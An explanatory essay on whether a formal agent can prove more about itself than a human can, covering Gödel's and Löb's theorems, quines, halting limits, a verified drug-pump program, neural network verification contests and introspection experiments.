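# Can a formal agent prove more about itself than a human can, and what limits self-reference sets

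## The question and the logic behind it

A formal agent is a computer program that decides at least part of its behaviour by proving statements from axioms. Its source code is a finite text, and it can prove things about that text as it can about any other. People have no written specification of their own brains. What they know about their own minds comes from introspection, from noticing what they do, and from experiments on other people. So it seems that a formal agent should be able to prove a great deal about itself that a human could never prove about themselves. But a group of theorems in mathematical logic, starting with Kurt Gödel's two incompleteness theorems (1931), limits what a formal reasoner can prove about itself, even when it has its complete source code.

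### The 2014 argument about AIXI

The question came up in roughly this form in 2014 on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI safety. The discussion was about AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable environment, weights each one by its simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, but Hutter also defined a computable version, AIXItl, which chooses among programs of length at most *l* that take at most *t* time per step. It uses a program only if it has found a proof that the program's claims about its own value are valid.

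Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, argued that agents of this design are "Cartesian". Their hypotheses describe a machine that sends them sensations and receives their actions, but none describes the agent's own reasoning as a physical process that the machine could damage. One obvious repair is to let the agent observe itself, and Bensinger's dialogue considers an AIXItl with a scanner that reports the state of each of its transistors. He answers that the agent could predict the scanner's readings perfectly and still give no weight to the possibility that damage to those transistors would corrupt its memories. A commenter who had discussed the problem with Hutter roughly summarized his more relaxed view, which is that the agent will form a model of itself by watching itself act through its own camera, much as people can see their own hand as they write.

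Several AIXI specialists read drafts of the criticism and replied anonymously. One conceded that AIXI cannot fully understand its own workings, but added that the same seems to be true of humans, and probably of every agent. This specialist had no formal version of the claim and tentatively guessed that the reason had to do with Gödel. A second said more confidently that neither machines nor humans can answer the most fundamental Gödelian questions about themselves, and that most practical thinking about self-modification does not require the answers.

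A related dispute arose under a different post, about an AIXItl that runs on a robot and loses a game because winning requires the robot to rewrite its own registers. A commenter objected that any trouble AIXI has reasoning about itself is either trouble that humans share or trouble it also has with other things. A human cannot reprogram her brain by force of will either. The post's author replied that human failure at a task is a poor reason to stop caring about it.

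Nobody in these threads proved anything about self-knowledge in general, and a proof was unlikely because "fully understand itself" had too many meanings. AIXI is missing from its own list of hypotheses because they are all computable and AIXI is not, which has little to do with Gödel. AIXItl needs on the order of *t*·2^*l* steps for each action, far more than the limit *t* it sets for the programs it considers. These facts are specific to two designs. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) later treated the commonly asserted failures of AIXI rigorously. Both facts concern what an agent can learn from observation, whereas Gödel's theorems concern proof and apply even when the agent already has all the facts about its code.

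### Three kinds of claim about oneself

Suppose that before each move, a chess program searches for proofs about the position and about its own code. It might try to prove any of the following.

- "On this position, my search routine stops within a billion steps." This is a behavioural claim: it concerns what the code outputs, or whether it halts (stops at some point, as opposed to running for ever).
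- "Whenever I prove that a line of play wins, it does win." This is a soundness claim: it concerns whether the things the program proves are true.
- "I will now move the rook." This is a decision claim: it concerns the action that the program is about to choose.

Soundness claims are not behavioural, even though everything a program does is output of its code, because they compare that output with the facts. A complete record of which statements the chess program proves would not show whether those statements are true.

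A claim about what an agent will decide is a claim about its program's output, but the agent proves it within the same computation that produces that output. Proving a theorem about someone else's program doesn't change that program. But if a chess program proves that it will move the rook, and its code reacts to such proofs, the proof may change the move. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which discusses agents that are part of the world they act on, describes a related puzzle. Such an agent's choice is itself a fact about the environment, and since the agent will take only one action, it is not clear what it means for that action to be better than the alternatives.

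The commenter's dilemma from 2014 could therefore be right about one of these kinds of claim and wrong about another.

### How arithmetic can describe proofs

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference whose proofs a program can check. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for the natural numbers. "PA proves A" means that the sentence A has a proof from PA's axioms.

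PA appears to be only about numbers, but Gödel let numbers stand for sentences. Each symbol can be given a digit, say 1 for "0", 2 for "=" and 3 for "not". The sentence "0=0" then has the code 121, and its negation has the code 3121. With another digit to mark line breaks, a whole proof becomes one number. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, points out that the details of the scheme do not matter as long as a program can carry it out. Programs are also texts, so the same method gives every program a number, and PA can then express claims such as "program 5,218 halts on input 7".

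Checking a proof is now a calculation. The arithmetical formula Prf(n, m) holds exactly when n is the code of a proof of the sentence with code m. PA proves Prf(n, m) whenever it holds and proves its negation whenever it fails. The provability predicate is defined using this formula. For a sentence A, □A (read "box A") is the arithmetical statement that some number codes a proof of A.

A search will eventually find a proof of A if one exists, and PA can then confirm it. But if none exists, the search goes on forever, and PA may be unable to prove that it will never find one.

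The provability predicate for PA obeys three rules, the derivability conditions, which David Hilbert and Paul Bernays formulated in 1939 and Martin Löb later streamlined:

1. If PA proves A, then PA proves □A.
2. PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
3. PA proves □A → □□A.

Condition 1 holds because any proof of A has some code n, and PA can verify by calculation that n codes a proof of A. Condition 2 holds because joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A and adding B as the last line gives a proof of B, and PA can describe this operation. Condition 3 requires carrying out the argument for condition 1 inside PA. According to the textbook chapter, which omits the details, the work takes about a dozen tedious pages.

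Formulas other than provability also satisfy these three conditions. One is "x is the code of a sentence", which is true of false sentences as well as true ones. The conditions also do not include the reflection principle, □A → A, or "if I can prove A, then A is true". Löb's theorem states exactly when a system can prove an instance of this principle.

### Self-reference without a regress

There is an old worry that a program cannot contain a full description of itself, because the description would have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end. The worry is mistaken, and a short example is enough to see why:

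Print the next phrase twice, the second time in quotes: "Print the next phrase twice, the second time in quotes:"

Anyone who follows this instruction ends up with the instruction itself, quotation marks included. Programmers call a program that prints its own text a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. In the language Python one takes two lines:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
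```

The first line stores a template with a gap marked `%r`. The second line fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template and prints the result. (Inside the template, `\n` stands for a line break and `%%` for a percent sign.) No part of the program contains the whole program; instead, the program uses the shorter template twice, once as an instruction and once as data.

A program that can print its own text can also keep that text in memory and work on it. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 makes this general. For any computable procedure Q with two inputs, x and y, there is a program *e* that behaves on every input y exactly as Q does on the pair (*e*, y). A programmer can therefore write "let x be my own source code" anywhere in a program, and the theorem guarantees that a program fitting that description exists.

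The proof has the same structure as the quine. Let S(u, v) be the program u with its first input fixed as v. Let *r* be the program that takes inputs u and y, works out the text S(u, u), and runs Q on that text and y. Now let *e* be S(*r*, *r*). Running *e* on y means running *r* on the inputs *r* and y, which by the definition of *r* means running Q on S(*r*, *r*) and y. Since S(*r*, *r*) is *e*, running *e* on y runs Q on the text of *e* and y.

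A formal agent can have its own program text without outside help. *Embedded Agency* notes that an agent inside its environment is smaller than that environment and cannot store an exact, detailed model of it. This limits what the agent can know about the world, but the limit does not extend to the agent's own program.

The regress does come back if a program tries to predict its own behavior by running itself. A program that begins by simulating itself to the end, on the same input, will simulate a program that does the same, and will never reach an answer. This is one reason to be interested in proof, since a proof about a computation can be much shorter than the computation and can cover infinitely many inputs at once.

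### The diagonal lemma and Gödel's second theorem

Sentences can refer to themselves by the same method. The diagonal lemma states that for any formula F(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence D such that PA proves D ↔ F(⌜D⌝), where ⌜D⌝ is the code number of D. So for any property of sentences that arithmetic can express, some sentence is provably equivalent to the claim that it has that property.

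D is built with an operation called diagonalization, which substitutes a formula's own code number for its one free variable. The operation is computable, so PA can represent it. Let B(x) be the formula "the diagonalization of x has property F", and let D be the diagonalization of B. Then D is the claim that the diagonalization of B has property F. PA can confirm by calculation that the diagonalization of B is D, so it proves that D holds if and only if D has property F.

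Gödel chose the property of having no proof. This gives a sentence G for which PA proves G ↔ ¬□G. If PA proved G, it would also prove □G by condition 1 and ¬□G by the equivalence, which is a contradiction. So if PA is consistent, G has no proof. Since G is equivalent to the claim that G has no proof, G is true. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rests on this argument.

The second theorem comes from running the argument inside PA. Write ⊥ for some plain falsehood such as "0 is not equal to 0". A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, so ¬□⊥ expresses the consistency of PA. Then PA proves each of these lines:

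1. G → (□G → ⊥), from the equivalence.
2. □(G → (□G → ⊥)), from line 1 by condition 1.
3. □G → (□□G → □⊥), from line 2 by condition 2, used twice.
4. □G → □□G, which is condition 3.
5. □G → □⊥, from lines 3 and 4.
6. ¬□⊥ → ¬□G, which is line 5 turned round.

If PA also proved ¬□⊥, it would prove ¬□G by line 6, and hence G. But a consistent PA does not prove G, so it does not prove its own consistency. The same is true of any consistent formal system that includes PA.

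*The Unprovability of Consistency* observes that a proof by PA of its own consistency would do very little to reassure someone who doubted PA, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency. PA's inability to prove its consistency matters more because no weaker system can prove it either. This defeats Hilbert's hope of using weak, uncontroversial systems to prove that strong ones are consistent. An agent that wants a proof that its own axioms are consistent has to get it from a system that assumes something those axioms do not supply.

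### Consistent but wrong

A system is sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound system is consistent, since a contradiction is never true, but a consistent system can be unsound, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem gives an example.

If PA is consistent, it remains consistent when we add the false axiom □⊥, "PA proves a contradiction". A contradiction in the enlarged system would give us a proof in PA that □⊥ is false. That would be a proof in PA of its own consistency, which does not exist. Suppose a program checks PA's proofs one by one and halts when it finds a contradiction. An agent that reasons from the enlarged axioms can prove that this program halts. In fact the program runs forever, but the agent will never find a contradiction in its own beliefs, however long it reasons.

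Consistency is therefore not enough for an agent that acts on what it proves. Soundness is also harder to state. Consistency is a single arithmetical sentence, but "everything I prove is true" needs a notion of truth, and the language of arithmetic cannot define truth for all arithmetical sentences. The nearest substitute in PA is the reflection principle, □A → A, taken separately for each sentence A.

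### What the halting theorem and Rice's theorem rule out

There are also limits on what can be decided about a program's behaviour. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide correctly, for every program and every input, whether that program halts on that input. Suppose H were such a program. By the recursion theorem, there is another program that obtains its own text and runs H on it. This program loops for ever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "runs for ever", so H is wrong about it in either case.

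In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to any property that some programs have and others lack, provided it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. No program can decide, for all programs, which ones have such a property. Examples include "outputs zero on every input" and "never recommends an illegal chess move". The proof again uses a program that does the opposite of its diagnosis. The program obtains its own text and runs the supposed decider on it. If the verdict is that it has the property, it imitates a program that lacks it; otherwise, it imitates a program that has it.

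These theorems rule out a single method that works for all programs. They do not prove that nobody can verify software, or that an AI system cannot know what it will do, though people sometimes read them that way. Each method fails on some program, but it does not follow that there is some program on which every method fails. PA can prove, for example, that a countdown from ten halts and that a bare endless loop does not. Rice's theorem does not apply to questions about a program's text, such as its length, or to questions with a time limit. Running a program for a thousand steps is enough to find out whether it halts within a thousand steps.

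The deciding programs in Turing's and Rice's arguments fail because they must handle every program, including ones built to defeat them. An agent with access to its own code has to analyse only that code, so these arguments leave room for it to prove some claims about its own behaviour. Whether it can prove a given claim depends on how its code is written, and a designer can write the code with such proofs in mind.

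However, every fixed formal system leaves some cases open. One example for PA is whether a program that searches PA for a contradiction ever halts. If PA is consistent, the program runs for ever, but PA cannot prove this, because the proof would also establish PA's own consistency. Proving that this short, completely transparent program never halts is therefore as hard as proving that PA is consistent.

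A program can also fail to prove a true claim about itself. By the recursion theorem, there is a program that obtains its own source code, searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that it never halts, and halts if it finds one. If it found one, it would halt, and PA could also prove that it halts by checking the finite run step by step, so PA would be inconsistent. Therefore, if PA is consistent, the program runs forever and PA never proves that it does. The program has its entire source code in memory, and the unprovable fact concerns only what that code does. A person who assumes that PA is consistent can prove this fact in a few lines, and so can a second program that has the same assumption as an axiom.

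## What a program can read about itself and a person cannot

Logicians devised the program that searches for a proof that it will never halt. Code engineers write to control machines is usually much easier to reason about, and an agent that runs on such code can establish things about itself that no person can establish about themselves.

### A proof about ten lines of code

Suppose an agent controls a pump that gives a patient a painkiller. The patient may receive at most ten units in total, so the agent must never give a dose that takes the total above ten. This is the whole program:

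```
left = 10
while True:
    wanted = read_request()
    if wanted < 0:
        wanted = 0
    if wanted > left:
        wanted = left
    dose = wanted
    left = left - dose
    give(dose)
```

Requests are whole numbers and may be negative or very large. Lines 4 to 7 turn a negative request into zero and reduce an excessive one to what is left.

A proof can show that the program never overdoses the patient, but testing cannot, because there are infinitely many possible sequences of requests. The proof uses a loop invariant, which is a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass. Let *total* be the amount the pump has given so far, a number that appears in the proof but not in the program. The invariant is that *left* + *total* = 10 and *left* ≥ 0.

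1. Before the first pass, *left* is 10 and *total* is 0, so the invariant holds.
2. Suppose it holds at the start of some pass. After line 5, *wanted* is at least 0. After line 7 it is also at most *left*, and it is still at least 0 because *left* is.
3. Line 9 lowers *left* by the dose and line 10 raises *total* by the same amount, so their sum is still 10. The dose is at most *left*, so *left* does not fall below 0. The invariant therefore holds at the end of the pass.
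4. By induction it holds after every pass. So *total* is always 10 − *left*, which is at most 10.

PA has an axiom of induction for exactly this kind of step, so the argument can become a formal proof that a program checks.

The hard part is choosing the invariant. "*Total* is at most 10" is true after every pass, but it doesn't work as an invariant by itself because it doesn't connect *total* with *left*, so nobody can use it to prove that the next dose will be safe. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes finding such annotations as the central burden of one major style of program verification. Language models are well suited to this, because they can propose plausible invariants and the verification engine will reject any that is false or does not carry over from one pass to the next. An agent could therefore annotate its own code with help from a language model it has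 no reason to trust. The same work warns against letting AI write the specification as well as the proof. Our proof shows that the patient gets at most ten units, but it would still be valid if ten units were a lethal dose.

The ten lines do not prove anything, but a larger program containing them can store its own text, as a quine does, and start the pump only after a proof checker has accepted the argument above. If no other part of that program can operate the pump or alter *left*, the theorem covers everything the agent will ever do with the pump. The program runs the same text it analysed, and the programming language's definition fixes what each line does.

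The agent can also experiment on itself more cleanly than a person can, because a person can't return to an earlier state and change only one thing. The agent can copy itself, send the copy a request for a million units, and see what comes out. It can then change line 7 in the copy and compare the results.

### What people have instead

A brain's closest equivalent to source code is its connectome, a map of its neurons and the synapses that connect them. In 2024, the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of a whole adult fruit fly brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. In 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with more than 200,000 cells and about 523 million synapses. The team had recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos. Later that year, a group led from the Janelia Research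 Campus released a single map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with about 166,000 neurons.

A cubic millimetre is roughly one five-hundredth of a mouse brain and less than a millionth of a human one. The method also requires cutting the tissue into extremely thin slices, so a person could not live to read a complete map of their own brain made this way.

A map of the brain's wiring would not be enough either. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986, and they still cannot derive the worm's behaviour from it. The diagram leaves out how strong the connections are and which chemicals are changing them at a given moment. Researchers have built simulations from the fly's wiring that correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding, but no agreed rule assigns an exact behaviour to each wiring diagram, as the definition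 of a programming language does for each program. Without such a rule, there is no formal description of a particular brain to prove theorems about.

People can introspect, but their introspection is less reliable than it feels. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) described an experiment in which 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but none mentioned position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked about it directly, virtually all denied that it had any effect. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour with a general theory of what would make someone act that way. In several of their studies, outsiders who only heard a description of the situation gave much the same explanations as the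 people who had been in it.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested whether people would notice being given something they had not chosen (*Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, 2005). They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 13% of 354 such trials. The figure rose to about 26% when it included everyone who claimed afterwards to have suspected something. Many of the others gave reasons that fitted only the face they were now holding. One man said he liked earrings, though the woman he had picked wore none.

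Critics of the stocking study point out that a shopper who looks from left to right may have found the last pair the nicest, in which case her report was accurate but incomplete. The photographs in the other experiment were of strangers, and people might notice the swap more often when they care about the choice. The experiments do show that people can be confidently mistaken about what caused a choice they made seconds earlier, whereas the pump agent can trace the cause of a dose to line 7. They don't show that people are wrong about whether they are in pain or what they are looking at.

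### Open weights and few theorems

The pump agent is easy to prove things about because an engineer designed it to be. Most current AI systems are built around a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called weights, adjusted during training. If the weights are open, anyone can download them along with the short program that multiplies and adds them. The network is then as readable as the pump agent, but if it is large, people can prove very little about what that calculation does.

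Network verification checks whether any input in a set, such as every image that differs from a certain photograph by at most 1/255 at each pixel, leads to a forbidden output. One method is to calculate the range of values each neuron can take. Suppose an input *x* lies between 0 and 1, two neurons both pass it on unchanged, and a third subtracts one result from the other. The third neuron always outputs 0, but a tool that tracks only ranges will calculate an output between −1 and 1. If it treats *x* below ½ and *x* above ½ as separate cases, it gets a range from −½ to ½ in each. More splitting gives tighter bounds but creates more cases to work through. The leading tools also track linear relationships, which solves this example without splitting, but they still need to split harder problems.

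There is an annual contest for these tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for thirteen of them, on 3,373 questions in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The field is growing: the previous year's contest, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe, drew eight teams. Both reports nevertheless call neural network verification an open problem. A success rate of 94% sounds better than it is, because the competing teams vote on which test sets go into the main track and the questions are narrow. These are some of them:

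| Network | Parameters | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for simple control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | Two properties hold in every state within fixed bounds |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence and its variants gets the right label |
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft | 13,000 | Ten properties of the advice, over ranges of five inputs |
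| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changes of up to 1/255 per pixel leave the label the same |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all of them leave the label the same |

The safety certificates come closest to the theorem about the pump, since they cover every system state within the bounds. They also involve some of the smallest networks and at most six state variables. Each image question concerns the neighbourhood of a single picture. In the sentence task, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which a tiny network then classifies. The tools verify only the tiny network.

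Another test set, SAT ReLU, shows why verification can be so slow. It encodes random logic puzzles of a kind called 3-SAT as networks, each of which can produce a certain output exactly when its puzzle has a solution. A fast way to verify every network would therefore solve all of these puzzles quickly, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues include six image classifiers trained this way. With 1,000 seconds per question, the best tool still failed to answer 2,994 of 60,000 questions about them, and for one network it failed on 14%. Two of the six had to tolerate changes of up to 8/255 per pixel on a standard set of small images. They labelled only about 57% of the images correctly, and the tool could prove the label both correct and robust for about 35%. Networks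 trained the ordinary way label well over 90% of the same images correctly, but they don't come with these proofs.

Even a "verified" result from a tool is weaker than a proof from PA. In the contest, one tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, another gave 58, and the winner gave one. Ladner and colleagues list requiring tools to output proofs as a long-term goal. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 questions with no recorded errors. Its developers built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding system, so AI systems can already help write software that analyses networks.

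Language models are harder to verify. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) states that the main formal methods so far work only on small networks, though it says verifying individual properties should become feasible for models with billions of parameters. It also notes that no adequate mathematical model exists of what it means to change a text without changing its meaning. This is a problem for specifying properties as much as for proving them. Nobody can yet write "never gives harmful medical advice" as a formula about outputs, so a faster verifier would still lack the right property to check.

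I think code access therefore matters much less for an agent of this kind. A language model with a copy of its own weights is in some ways closer to a person holding their own connectome than to the pump agent. It can still copy itself and test the copy, which is a real advantage, but those tests don't prove how it will behave in cases it hasn't tested.

### The price of predicting oneself

Even a program that can read its own code may have no quick way to work out what it will output. One example is a program D that takes the text of a program *q* as input. D runs *q* on *q*'s own text for at most T steps, where T may grow with the length of the text. D outputs 1 if *q* outputs 0 in that time, and 0 otherwise.

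Suppose some program *q* could predict D's output on every input within T steps. When D is given the text of *q*, it runs *q* on that text, gets the prediction of its own output, and outputs something else. So no such *q* exists. Any program that always predicts D correctly must sometimes take more than T steps. D itself takes only somewhat longer than T, because simulating another program adds some overhead, so no general method can predict a program like D much faster than running it. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns turned this argument into the time hierarchy theorem in 1965.

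D is a special case because its author built it to contradict predictions. The pump agent is easy to predict. If all the requests are positive, the total after any number of them is their sum or ten, whichever is smaller. But an agent that does a long computation before each action may have no such shortcut, and then it can find out exactly what it will decide only by running that computation.

This weakens the case for formal agents less than it seems to. A formal agent can hope to prove that its next action will be within certain limits without knowing what the action will be, just as we proved that the pump never exceeds ten units without having to predict any dose. Bensinger's fictional defender of AIXI similarly argues that a small program can contain generalizations about larger ones, just as a brain can think about a galaxy. People also often have to finish deliberating to learn what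 they will choose, and they cannot prove limits on that choice beforehand.

### Code and the machine that runs it

The proof about the pump assumes that the computer does what the program tells it to. *Left* starts at 10, which is 01010 in binary. If a cosmic ray flips the first digit, *left* becomes 26, and the agent will give the patient up to 26 units. The proof is still correct about the program, but the machine is no longer running that program.

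Bianca Schroeder and colleagues (2009) found in *DRAM Errors in the Wild* that about a third of the Google servers they studied had at least one correctable memory error per year. To guard against such errors, the agent can keep three copies of *left* and take a majority vote before each use. A designer can then prove that the agent never exceeds ten units as long as no more than one copy goes wrong between votes. But that condition is a new assumption about the hardware, and only measurement supports it.

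Rounding produces a milder version of the same gap. Many verification algorithms treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, but computers round. In the usual 64-bit format, adding 1 to 10^16 and then subtracting 10^16 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. So a property that holds for the exact network can fail when the network runs on a computer. The competition's earlier rules allowed small numerical violations, so in principle two tools could give contradictory answers and both be right. Under the 2026 rules, each counterexample is checked on one fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that even this cannot settle the most borderline cases independently of the implementation. Some tools account for rounding in their proofs. PyRAT, which came third, does so when it runs on an ordinary processor.

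An agent could in principle model its hardware as well as its code, but its memory cannot hold the position of every atom in the chip it runs on. *Embedded Agency* describes the same kind of limit on an agent's models of its environment.

Some designs do worse than this limit requires. Bensinger's AIXItl with a scanner, for example, would have no reason to shield its transistors from cosmic rays. In the comments on *Failures of an Embodied AIXI*, a commenter who had long disputed this kind of claim traced the signals through a simulated version of the agent and found that the simulated circuits never determine the agent's next output, which enters the model from outside as a free choice. The commenter later wondered whether both sides had misread the definition of AIXI, so the exchange did not settle the matter. An agent that takes a theorem about its code to be a theorem about its chips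 would make a similar mistake, even if its theory of the world were ordinary.

### Evidence from other people

Bensinger admits in the dialogue that he knows little about his own brain and could not say in detail what a hallucinogen he had never tried would do to him. But he can watch what happens to other people who take drugs, suffer brain damage or die, and he can experiment on mice. Since he believes he is the same kind of thing as they are, he can apply what he learns to himself. On his account, AIXI cannot apply its observations to itself in this way, because it never identifies itself with any machine it observes. Even two physically identical agents of this type could not learn about themselves from each other.

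That is a criticism of AIXI and does not apply to formal agents in general. A program that knows its own text can recognize another machine running the same text, and from a thousand such machines it could learn how often their memory fails. For people, though, other people are by far the best source of evidence about how they themselves work. An anaesthetist who has put ten thousand patients to sleep has excellent reason to believe that the same drug would work on her. Her evidence comes from real brains with all their faults, including ones nobody has described, and a proof about code leaves such faults out. The evidence is still not a proof, since she may be the rare patient who stays awake.

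## Löb's theorem and what it forbids

The theorem about the pump concerns doses, but a designer may want a more general assurance that whenever the agent proves something is safe, it is safe. For a single sentence P, this assurance is the reflection principle □P → P. The principle doesn't require P to be true or to have a proof, but PA can prove the principle only for sentences that PA already proves. This result is Löb's theorem.

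The theorem grew out of a question that Leon Henkin asked in 1952. Gödel's sentence is provably equivalent to its own unprovability, and PA cannot prove it if PA is consistent. Henkin asked whether PA can prove a sentence H that is provably equivalent to its own provability (PA proves H ↔ □H). Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it can. His argument uses only one half of the equivalence, □H → H, so PA proves any sentence S for which it proves □S → S.

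### The proof, line by line

*The Unprovability of Consistency* introduces the proof through Curry's paradox. Let S be the sentence "If S is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose S is true. Then if S is true, Santa Claus exists, and since we supposed S is true, he exists. This shows that if S is true, Santa Claus exists, which is S itself. So S is true, and Santa Claus exists.

Arithmetic avoids this paradox because no arithmetical formula defines truth. But it has a formula for provability, and Löb's proof uses the same argument with "provable" in place of "true". The paradox relies on the step from "S is true" to S, and the assumption □P → P supplies the corresponding step for P.

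Suppose that PA proves □P → P. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence S for which PA proves S ↔ (□S → P). PA then proves each of the following lines.

1. S → (□S → P). This is one half of the equivalence: if S holds, then a proof of S would be enough for P.
2. □(S → (□S → P)). Line 1 has a proof, so by condition 1 PA proves that it has one.
3. □S → □(□S → P). By condition 2, anyone with a proof of S could join it to the proof of line 1 and get a proof of □S → P.
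4. □S → (□□S → □P). By condition 2 again, a proof of □S would then complete a proof of P.
5. □S → □□S. This is condition 3: if S has a proof, then so does the statement that S has a proof.
6. □S → □P. Line 5 supplies what line 4 still needed, so a proof of S would lead to a proof of P.
7. □P → P. This is the assumption.
8. □S → P. By lines 6 and 7, if S has a proof, then P is true.
9. S. Line 8 is the right-hand side of the equivalence, so S follows.
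10. □S. PA has now proved S, so by condition 1 it proves that S has a proof.
11. P. This follows from lines 8 and 10.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when P is the falsehood ⊥. An implication with a false conclusion holds exactly when its premise is false, so □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. If PA proves its own consistency, it proves □⊥ → ⊥, and by Löb's theorem it also proves ⊥. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency.

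### What a consistent system cannot prove

If PA proves P, it also proves □P → P, because an implication with a true conclusion holds whatever its premise. Löb's theorem is the converse, that if PA proves □P → P, it also proves P. PA therefore proves the reflection principle □P → P for exactly the sentences it proves. If PA is consistent, there are many sentences it does not prove, and it cannot prove the reflection principle for any of them.

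Nobody has proved or refuted Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Most mathematicians would grant that if PA proves the conjecture, the conjecture is true. But PA cannot prove that implication unless it proves the conjecture itself. If the conjecture were false, PA could confirm a counterexample by calculation, so a PA proof of the conjecture would make PA inconsistent. The implication therefore follows if we assume that PA is consistent, but PA cannot prove that assumption.

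The chess program faces the same limit in proving its own soundness. If it reasons from PA and PA is consistent, then for any line of play that loses, the program cannot prove "if I prove that this line wins, then it wins."

PA also cannot prove ¬□P, the statement that P has no proof in PA, for any sentence P. This statement implies □P → P, because an implication with a false premise is true. So if PA proved ¬□P, it would prove P by Löb's theorem and □P by condition 1, which contradicts ¬□P. However long an agent that reasons from PA searches for a proof of P without finding one, it cannot prove that none exists. Even if it proves that P is false, it cannot conclude that it will never prove P, because that step assumes its own consistency.

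A designer could add the missing principle, □P → P for every sentence P, as an axiom schema, with □ still referring to proofs from PA alone. The enlarged system is sound if PA is, and it proves that PA is consistent. But Löb's theorem applies to the enlarged system too, so if that system is consistent, it cannot prove every instance of the principle for its own proofs. The designer could instead use the diagonal lemma to write axioms in which □ refers to proofs from the enlarged system, including the new axioms. That system proves every instance of its own reflection principle, so by Löb's theorem it proves every sentence and is inconsistent. An agent faces a similar problem when it has to trust a successor that uses the same proof system.

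### What PA can still prove about itself

The proof about the pump derives a statement about doses from the program's text, without using a reflection principle. An agent that has proved this statement can act on it without first proving that its proofs are reliable. Löb's theorem does not rule out any of the theorems an agent can prove about how its code behaves.

Condition 3, □P → □□P, also still holds, so an agent can prove that if it has a proof of P, it can prove that it has one. PA can also prove Löb's theorem about itself, in the form □(□P → P) → □P. Substituting ⊥ for P gives □¬□⊥ → □⊥, which means that if PA proves its own consistency, PA is inconsistent. So an agent that reasons from PA can prove this limit on its own reasoning. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that the derivability conditions and this form of Löb's theorem are enough to derive every law built from □ and the ordinary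 logical connectives that PA proves for all sentences.

For each particular number *n*, PA also proves "if *n* codes a proof of P, then P." If *n* does code a proof of P, then PA proves P, and the implication follows. If it does not, PA proves this by calculation, and the implication holds because its premise is false. Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, credits Gödel with first noticing the difference between this principle and □P → P. The premise of □P → P is "some number codes a proof of P", and no single calculation covers every number.

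PA has infinitely many axioms, because it has an induction axiom for each formula. For each finite set of these axioms, PA proves that the set is consistent. PA cannot define truth for all arithmetical sentences, but it can define truth for sentences up to any fixed level of complexity, measured by how deeply they nest "for all" and "there exists". A proof from finitely many axioms can be rewritten so that no line exceeds a certain level. PA can then show that every line is true by the definition for that level and that ⊥ is not, so no such proof ends in ⊥.

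PA has a separate consistency proof for each finite selection of its axioms, but no single proof that covers them all. It therefore does not prove its own consistency, even though any contradiction in PA would use only finitely many axioms. Gadsby notes that PA also proves reflection for each of its finite parts. A designer could therefore have an agent search for proofs with a finite part of PA and use the whole of PA to prove that whatever the search establishes is true. The agent would still have no such guarantee for its proofs from the whole of PA.

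### Proofs of limited length

A real agent has finite memory and will never see a proof with 10^100 symbols, so perhaps it needs to trust only proofs it could find. For any fixed *n* and any P, PA does prove □ₙP → P, where □ₙP means "P has a proof of at most *n* symbols".

The obvious argument has two cases. If P has a proof of at most *n* symbols, PA proves P, and the implication follows. If it has none, PA can verify this by checking every text of at most *n* symbols. The premise is then false, so the implication is true.

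With an alphabet of two symbols, there are 2^(*n*+1) − 1 such texts, so the proof in the second case is roughly 2^*n* long. Even when *n* is 100, far too short for an interesting proof, it must deal with about 2.5 × 10^30 texts. The proof is also useless as a source of trust, because once the agent has checked every text, it knows whether P has a short proof and no longer needs to know what would follow if it did.

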